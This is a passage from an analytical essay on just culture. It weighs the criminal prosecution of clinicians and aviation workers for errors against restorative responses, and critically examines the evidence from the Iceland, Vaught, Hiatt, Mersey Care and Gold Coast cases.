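*Criminalisation of human error in health care* (Sigurgeirsdóttir, 2020), a later study from Iceland, has more data but does not settle the matter. It examined the prosecution of an intensive-care nurse whose patient died in 2012. The morning after the death, managers asked the nurse whether she had emptied a small balloon on the patient's breathing tube. She took the question to mean that she had not, and blamed herself. The hospital's analysis later found that the timing did not fit, because a full balloon would have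 killed the patient within 15 minutes, but his heart stopped after about 30. Prosecutors charged her in May 2014, and a court acquitted her in December 2015. The case suggests another reason to keep early admissions out of court, since a shocked person may confess to something that did not happen.

In 2019 Sigurgeirsdóttir surveyed Iceland's practising nurses, and 1,958 (68%) replied. Among those who described the prosecution's effect on nurses in general, 30% thought nurses now considered more carefully whether and whom to tell when something went wrong. But 21% thought nurses were more likely to report an unexpected incident, and 9% thought they were less likely to document one. These figures reflect nurses' opinions about their colleagues five years after the charge. Sigurgeirsdóttir also describes significant drops in documented incidents at the hospital's two intensive-care units after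 the death and after the prosecution, but gives no counts.

### The case for prosecution

In 1996 a ValuJet airliner caught fire in flight and crashed, killing 110 people. Mechanics at a contractor, SabreTech, had loaded oxygen generators into the plane's hold without safety caps. As Dekker recounts, the editor of *Aviation Week and Space Technology* called this "willful negligence" and argued that prosecutors were right to bring charges. "There has to be some fear", he wrote, that failing to do one's job correctly could lead to prosecution.

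Dekker replies that such fear suppresses reports without reducing errors. That does not fully answer the editor, because the charges after the crash, according to Hudson, included making false statements, and a person who signs a false statement can consider the penalty first. Punishing lies about safety work may also protect reporting systems, which depend on people telling the truth.

Supporters of prosecution also appeal to equality before the law. They argue that if a driver who kills someone through a moment's inattention may face a court, a nurse should not be exempt. Dekker's 2010 review excludes road accidents because nearly everyone drives and drivers have a great deal of individual control. This explains why the public accepts prosecuting drivers, but it is a weaker reason for treating nurses differently. A better reason is that a nurse's report may prevent another death, whereas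 few drivers file reports that anyone learns from.

The bereaved may want a public account of what happened. Hudson thinks people can usually accept an early and humble admission, and that they take legal action when professionals deny things or cover them up. But a confidential reporting system can look like a cover-up. Dekker acknowledges that protecting reports from prosecutors can also keep them from patients and families who have every right to the information.

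### Other ways to decide whom to prosecute

Dekker considers three arrangements that would reduce ordinary prosecutors' power. The first is a judge of instruction, who examines a prosecutor's case and decides whether it may go ahead. According to SKYbrary, the Netherlands developed a version of this after the Delta case, with an industry panel to advise the judge. Such a judge can consider a prosecution's effect on reporting, but only if the panel fairly represents the people affected.

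Some countries instead place the prosecutor inside the aviation regulator. The prosecutor then understands the work, but the regulator may have contributed to the incident through poor oversight and may prefer to blame a pilot. Dekker sees little protection against this conflict of interest beyond the regulator's self-restraint and the chance of an appeal.

Professional disciplinary boards can warn practitioners or take away their licences without involving a criminal court. But the boards vary in quality, and a court must still decide when a case is too serious to leave to them. In the Swedish case, the medical board let the nurse keep her licence, but she was still convicted. The Supreme Court held that the existence of a separate disciplinary procedure was irrelevant to her criminal liability.

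Hudson proposed that prosecutors and the aviation industry jointly publish a list of unacceptable behaviours and grant immunity for reports of anything else. This would tell controllers in advance what they could safely report, which none of Dekker's three arrangements does. It would also bring back the written line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour that Dekker distrusts, although both sides would draw it.

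Eurocontrol has tried to improve prosecutors' judgement directly. *Just Culture…Revisited* (2023), an issue of its safety magazine, describes a course that has brought prosecutors and judges together with aviation professionals for about ten years. Eurocontrol's *Just Culture Guidance Material for Interfacing with the Judicial* (2022) repeats Dekker's point that clear arrangements about who draws the line make legal consequences more predictable. Dekker studied the question on a Eurocontrol grant, so the guidance is not independent support for his point.

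The 2023 magazine also includes two articles on artificial intelligence. In one, Marc Baumgartner and Stathis Malakis ask whether the "just culture playbook" needs to expand.

### Vaught, Kentucky and Chester

On 25 March 2022, in the best-known recent prosecution, a Tennessee jury convicted the nurse RaDonda Vaught of criminally negligent homicide and abuse of an impaired adult (Human Factors 101, *Is human error a crime?*, 2022). She had meant to give a patient a sedative but instead gave a drug that paralyses the muscles, and the patient died. She had also overridden the drug cabinet's controls and missed warnings about the drug, so prosecutors could point to more than a single slip. A judge sentenced her to three years' probation.

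PSNet's *Nurses* (2022), a short notice about press coverage of the verdict, records the concern that clinicians would stop disclosing errors for fear of prosecution. Kentucky acted on that concern in 2024 with a law that gives health workers immunity from criminal liability for harm they cause while providing care. The immunity excludes gross negligence and wanton, wilful, malicious or intentional misconduct. Immunity for a Kentucky nurse in Vaught's position would therefore depend on whether a prosecutor or court considered overriding the cabinet grossly negligent.

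Prosecutors usually pursue the people closest to the event, where, as Hudson observes, the evidence is strongest. In mid-2025, however, police in England arrested three former senior managers of the Countess of Chester Hospital, where Lucy Letby had worked, on suspicion of gross negligence manslaughter.

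## The restorative response, step by step, and its results

A hospital or an airline cannot stop a prosecutor, but it still decides how to treat its own staff and the people they have harmed. Dekker's one-page *Restorative Just Culture Checklist* sets out his procedure. Whoever runs the response marks the organisation's progress on each item to show what is unfinished.

### Hurts, needs and obligations

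The first step is to acknowledge everyone the incident has hurt. Dekker lists four main parties, including the organisation, whose reputation may suffer, and the community, whose members saw the event or have to live with it. The organisation then works out with the other parties what each one needs and what each should do for the others.

| Party | Needs | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| First victims | Information, access, restitution, reassurance that it will not happen again | Tell their story and take part |
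| Second victims | Psychological first aid, compassion, reinstatement | Tell the truth, express remorse, help others learn |
| Organisation | Information, leverage for change, a repaired reputation | Take part, offer help, look for fixes in the system |
| Community | Information about the incident and its aftermath, reassurance | Take part and be willing to forgive |

Two entries look odd. First victims may need restitution, but nobody is assigned to pay it, unless the organisation's offer of help covers it. The first victims also have obligations, even though they did nothing wrong. Dekker probably means only that the process can't work without their participation, but a grieving family could easily take this as pressure.

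Forgiveness comes next, and Dekker treats it as a process that takes time. The practitioner confesses by telling the truth about what happened and their part in it. They express remorse and discuss how to put things right. The others may then forgive them, though Dekker accepts that some never will and that practitioners may struggle to forgive themselves.

The last step is to check the response against four goals. Moral engagement means those involved have accepted appropriate responsibility and asked what the right thing to do is now. Emotional healing means they have had help with grief, guilt and humiliation. Reintegration means getting the practitioner back to work, and organisational learning means finding and dealing with the causes beyond that one person.

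Dekker thinks dismissing the practitioner tends to obstruct the other three goals, and asks, "If you fire someone, what have you fixed?" Sometimes dismissal removes a danger to the next patient, as with the surgeon in New Zealand. Making the practitioner's return one of the procedure's goals partly settles in advance whether to dismiss them.

### A pilot answers to his squadron

In late 2019 a Dutch air force pilot crossed a set limit three times in a short period during an operation. Boskeljon-Horst, van Baarle and Snoek (2024) describe what followed in *Helden zonder schurken* ("Heroes without villains"), based on interviews with 29 people.

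The pilot's commander sent him home to the Netherlands, heard his explanation and considered the matter closed. But colleagues in the pilot's unit complained that he had got off too lightly, because similar conduct had led to sanctions before. After talking to the pilot, the commander called a safety standdown, in which a unit stops all its work to discuss safety.

On Dekker's checklist, the colleagues are the community. They had lost trust in someone they had to work with and wanted an explanation. The pilot, who was thinking of leaving the air force, needed a way back into the group. His obligation was to tell them the truth, theirs was to hear him out, and the commander's was to bring them together.

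Another man spoke first. He had received the wrong ammunition for a firing exercise, judged that it would only make a bigger bang, and gone ahead without telling his superior. He used slides to explain the pressure he had been under and how he had made the decision. The audience made disapproving noises and asked whether he had known the rules or hadn't cared. During the coffee break, some of his close colleagues said they would hesitate to tell their own story at a standdown.

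The pilot then stood almost among the audience, with no slides or notes, and did not go through the three incidents. For 45 minutes he talked about his background, strengths and weaknesses. He said how sorry he was that people had lost trust in him. He admitted that he would always push limits, but promised to look for colleagues who could help him handle this and to do everything he could to bring them home safely. The room was silent until one of the most experienced members of the unit thanked him and said it could have happened to any of them. The gossip stopped, and the pilot stayed in the air force.

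Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues attribute the different reactions to the pilot's willingness to be vulnerable. That is plausible, but it is awkward for Dekker's procedure, because the audience turned on the first speaker, who did what the checklist calls confession, and forgave the pilot, who largely skipped that stage. If forgiveness depends on who gives the more moving speech, a shy or inarticulate person will do badly for reasons unrelated to justice.

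The standdown achieved healing and reintegration for the pilot, but what the organisation learned is less clear. The researchers write that the unit learned from the incidents but describe no change in how it works. They also concede that the day was only partly restorative, and that even this happened by chance.

### The second victim and Kimberly Hiatt

Dekker wrote a book about practitioners' experience of such events, *Second Victim: Error, Guilt, Trauma and Resilience* (2013). The physician Albert Wu introduced the term "second victim" in a BMJ editorial in March 2000 because he wanted doctors to get emotional support after an error.

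*Medical errors during training* quotes a definition of second victims as health workers traumatised by an error or an unexpected injury to a patient. They often feel guilt, remorse, anger and personal responsibility, and doubt their own skills. Studies of junior doctors have linked errors to burnout, depression and loss of empathy. The link could run in either direction, because exhausted doctors may make more errors.

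Dekker told PSNet that nurses can list everything in the system that contributed to a mistake and still feel guilty, because a patient trusted them. He claimed that recovery depends much more on the person's community and the organisation's support than on strength of character. He based this on people he had dealt with himself. Wu's interview with PSNet supports half of the claim. People who felt supported reported better long-term outcomes, but those who were already stressed, or prone to anxiety or depression, were much more likely to have problems afterwards. Wu added that long-term data were scarce. Support clearly seems worth giving, but nobody has shown that it matters more than the person's prior stress or temperament.

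Dekker's example was Kimberly Hiatt, an intensive-care nurse at Seattle Children's Hospital. Reader's Digest's *The Truth About What Happens* recounts that in September 2010 a doctor told her to give a frail nine-month-old baby 140 milligrams of calcium chloride. She calculated the volume in her head, assuming that each millilitre contained 10 milligrams, and gave 14 millilitres. Each millilitre contained 100 milligrams, so the baby received ten times the intended dose. Around lunchtime another doctor noticed the baby's heart rate rising, and a blood test showed too much calcium.

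When Hiatt realised her error, she immediately told the staff around her. According to KING 5, a Seattle television station, it was her only serious medical error in a 24-year career. The nursing blogger Josephine Ensign found from the records that Hiatt also told the parents, with the lead physician's support, as she writes in *Unique Closure*. The baby died, and the hospital told the state's Nursing Commission that the death was "as a result" of the overdose, but the medical examiner's final report left it unclear whether the overdose had contributed.

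The hospital dismissed Hiatt soon after the death. According to Ensign's *To Err Is Human* (2011), the commission later let her practise only under restrictions, with four years' probation, and no one would employ her on those terms. Hiatt killed herself seven months after the error.

Hiatt had done nearly everything the checklist requires of a second victim, but the hospital offered her neither compassion nor reinstatement. The case is a strong argument for treating people better, whether or not it proves anything about resilience. A single case can't show that the dismissal caused her death. The case also doesn't quite fit Dekker's view that dismissal hinders learning, because the hospital tightened its checks on calcium chloride around the time it dismissed her.

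### The dispute over the term

Many harmed patients and bereaved families dislike the phrase "second victim". In *Abandon the term "second victim"* (2019), Clarkson, Haskell and two colleagues asked health workers to stop using the phrase. All four writers had lost a child or a parent after medical errors.

They considered programmes to support staff crucial, but objected to the word "victim". Victims bear no responsibility for what happened, they argued, so a hospital that applies the word to staff implies that the harm was bad luck. Of the actual victims, they wrote, "We arranged their funerals and buried them." They also argued that the term had drawn attention away from patients. Research on clinicians' distress was growing, but there was still little research on families or help for them, and a web search for "victim of medical error" mostly returned pages about clinicians.

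Others object to the numbering. ProPublica's *When Doctors Feel Pain After a Medical Mistake* quotes Bart Windrum, a member of a patients' group, as saying that family members are the second victims and providers "at best 3rd victims".

Two replies appeared in the BMJ that May. Lawton, Johnson and colleagues (2019), in *Supporting doctors who make mistakes*, wrote that they had rarely, if ever, met a health professional who did not punish themselves for harming a patient. Some then check obsessively or order needless tests, which doesn't help patients either. Only a third of UK physicians said their organisation supported them adequately. Lawton and her colleagues had considered "second casualty" as an alternative, and defended keeping "victim" only until people agreed on a better term. Gómez-Durán, Tolchinsky and colleagues (2019), in *Neglecting the "second victim" will not help harmed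 patients*, argued that the term had benefited everyone and need not diminish patients' suffering.

The replies make a good case for support, but Clarkson and her colleagues had never disputed that, and a hospital could stop using the word and still keep all its counsellors. The replies do less to answer the complaint about attention. Lawton and colleagues had just launched a website for clinicians, while the one for patients and families was still under discussion.

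Dekker has his own reason to drop the term "second victim", since moral engagement requires practitioners to accept responsibility and "victim" suggests that they have none. But the vocabulary has spread, and *Mapping the Second Victim Experience Among Western Nurses*, a 2026 review, calls the institution's reputation the third victim and patients who are harmed later the fourth. Dekker's checklist also includes an organisation's damaged reputation among the hurts, though a hospital that has harmed a child has a weaker claim to sympathy than the family or the nurse.

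### Mersey Care

The best-known attempt to run a whole organisation this way is at Mersey Care, an NHS trust (a public body that provides health services) in north-west England. Over 18 months from 2015, it replaced investigations of supposed offenders with conversations among everyone involved in an incident. It removed judgemental language from its policies, appointed "just culture ambassadors" and stopped suspending staff unless there was evidence of a threat. Staff had experienced suspension as a punishment, though the trust had never meant it as one.

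Mannat Kaur, Dekker and three colleagues published an evaluation in 2019. They put the benefit at about £2.5 million a year, roughly 1% of the trust's costs, and reached it as follows:

1. They corrected salary costs for inflation and for the trust's acquisitions. This gave £157 million in each of the two financial years before April 2016, then £143 million and £154 million in the next two.
2. They compared the two-year averages, found a fall of about £9 million, and turned this into £4 million a year.
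3. They added about £1 million, made up of £270,000 less in legal costs and £700,000 less in termination payments.
4. They attributed half of the £5 million to the programme and half to other things.

The last step is an assumption, which the evaluation calls conservative but does not derive from any data. The second step is hard to follow, because the averages are already annual and there is no obvious reason to halve the difference. Without the halving, the saving would be larger, but most of it comes from a single year. By 2017/18 salary costs were only £3 million below their earlier level. The savings that the evaluation traces to particular causes are also small, at around £50,000 a year from paid suspensions and £110,000 from sickness absence. It attributes the rest of the £4 million to higher productivity, which nobody measured directly.

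Disciplinary and suspension cases in two of the trust's divisions fell from 66 to 37. This shows that managers carried out the policy, but not whether they were right to pursue fewer cases. The Thirlwall Inquiry has made that question harder to ignore.

Reports of adverse events rose by 7 to 18% a year between 2014 and 2017. Kaur and her colleagues take this as a sign of openness, assuming that the number of actual incidents stayed much the same. But the period starts before the programme, so some of the rise may already have been under way. Staff turnover also began to fall in early 2015, and the trust was taking part in a national scheme to retain staff.

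The evaluation had no comparison trust, and Mersey Care was changing in other ways. NHS England's *Just and learning culture central to improving care* notes that the trust had more than doubled in size in recent years, largely through acquisitions. The evaluators adjusted the costs for this growth but not the turnover figures. They interviewed managers and staff representatives but no front-line workers or patients. Two of the five authors, Joe Rafferty and Amanda Oates, were the trust's chief executive and its director of workforce, and the holders of both posts were interviewed. Dekker's ideas had partly inspired the programme.

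In *Humanizing harm*, Wailling, Kooijman and colleagues (2022) advise caution about the findings because of the study's design. They also see the absence of patients and families as a problem if the aim is to change the response to harm for everyone. Robert de Boer, who co-wrote the evaluation, later wrote a chapter with Kaptein on measuring such programmes, *Evaluating culture restorative practices*. They describe the evidence of economic benefits as anecdotal, which seems about right.

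### The Gold Coast

More detailed evidence comes from a mental health service on Australia's Gold Coast, which adopted a restorative way of reviewing incidents in late 2018. In *Restorative just culture significantly improves stakeholder inclusion, second victim experiences* (2022), Turner, Sveticic and colleagues, again including Dekker, compared the service before and after this change. They surveyed staff in 2017 and 2019 and received 297 and 315 replies, about half the workforce each time. They also compared the recommendations from 39 incidents in the two years before the change with those from 19 incidents in the year after.

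| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Staff afraid of disciplinary action | 34.9% | 27.3% |
| Staff who felt blamed after an event | 20.3% | 16.5% |
| Staff who trusted the hospital to handle events fairly | 25.3% | 40.3% |
| Staff who said it offered help with the effects | 42.2% | 62.2% |
| Recommendations per incident | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| Recommendations that auditors rated weak | 73.2% | 61.3% |

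The gain in trust is large, although most staff still did not say they trusted the hospital. Most recommendations were still "weak" after the change, meaning that they relied on people behaving differently, for example by following a new rule. Auditors rated only 8% strong. Turner and her colleagues reply that measures such as better team coordination count as weak on the standard scale but may suit a complex service better. They may be right, but the argument would be more convincing if they had made it before the results.

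The incidents also differed. All 39 earlier incidents involved death or permanent harm, and 34 were suicides. Only 9 of the later 19 were that serious, because the service had begun to review near misses and suicide attempts too. Reviewing more kinds of incident is an improvement in itself, but it makes the two sets of recommendations hard to compare. The service had also introduced a peer-support programme for staff, which could explain some of the survey results. The study had no comparison group, and Turner and colleagues did not measure whether fewer patients came to harm.

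Families had a limited role in the process. Reviewers recorded seeking the views of patients or carers in 11 of the 19 incidents. Everyone they approached agreed to contribute, but the researchers did not measure what families thought of the experience.

New Zealand did more for patients when it responded to injuries from surgical mesh, an implant that supports weakened tissue. Harmed patients helped design the process, along with clinicians and policy makers. Wailling and colleagues report that facilitators prepared people for meetings and asked them how and to whom they wanted to tell their stories. The evaluators concluded that such a process can meet the needs of most patients, families and responsible parties, and that it should run alongside existing regulation. This is better evidence about first victims than either hospital programme offers, but it comes from a national response to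 many injuries over time, not from a hospital's immediate response to a single error.

### Why restoration fails in punitive organisations

Leonie Boskeljon-Horst, Vincent Steinmetz and Dekker (2024) tried to find out what a restorative response needs to succeed. They compared seven cases: five from the Dutch armed forces (including the standdown), one from a Dutch hospital and one from a European airline. They drew eight conditions from these cases and sorted them into three groups.

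| Group | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Leadership | How leaders first react; what their organisation expects of them; whether they consider any view but their own; whether people can disagree without damaging relationships |
| Fear and political room for manoeuvre | Attention from politicians, the public and the media; attention from regulators and courts |
| Engagement of the second victim | Whether leaders acknowledge the person's distress; whether the person can safely disclose everything |

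The military cases show how a punitive organisation can keep leaders from responding differently, even when they might prefer to. When students shared doctored Second World War images of themselves and their teachers in a WhatsApp group, defence leaders called them right-wing extremists and decided that dismissal was appropriate before anyone had investigated how the joke had developed. The students kept their places but faced discipline. Commanders believed that a firm response helped their careers and a gentle one could end them. The commander behind the standdown was able to resist this pressure because he had already been told he would not be promoted again.

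Restoration can also fail later. Another pilot in the Dutch interviews had performed a fly-by that the media called needlessly risky. His unit discussed it and decided that the risks were normal for such a display. After his annual appraisal, his commander told him that if investigators came, he should "take one for the team". A squadron that forgives a pilot privately but later makes him take the blame in public probably loses more trust than one that punished him openly from the start.

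In a third case, a specialist in dangerous goods told his supervisor six times that a load was badly packed and labelled. The supervisor sent it anyway. Inspectors happened to be at the destination, and the specialist received fifteen fines of up to €1,500 each. The authorities later withdrew the fines, but he suffered burnout and left the profession. His former manager never acknowledged what had happened to him.

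The hospital case went better for the parents, whose baby had died after surgery. They had rejected the hospital's explanations and threatened to sue, until a retired surgeon with no connection to the hospital went through the records with them and answered their questions. They came to accept the death. But the team that had operated took no part, so the conversation did not repair the family's relationship with them. A clear, independent explanation may sometimes be what a family needs most, and it doesn't require confession or forgiveness.

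These are hypotheses, and Boskeljon-Horst and Steinmetz present them as such. The researchers had observed or facilitated the aftermath of the incidents they analysed, and seven cases are too few to separate the effects of eight conditions.

The airline's arrangement is the most practical of the seven, because it does not depend on a brave commander. After a puzzling flight, the crew can watch a reconstruction of it and explain what they were thinking. The company and the crew's representatives agree the rules in writing beforehand, and someone from an independent department runs the session. Once a crew takes part, the airline cannot start a disciplinary process or a safety investigation against them. This gives pilots good reason to be frank. However, what they disclose never enters a written report, and if a session revealed something reckless, the airline would already have given up its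 power to act.
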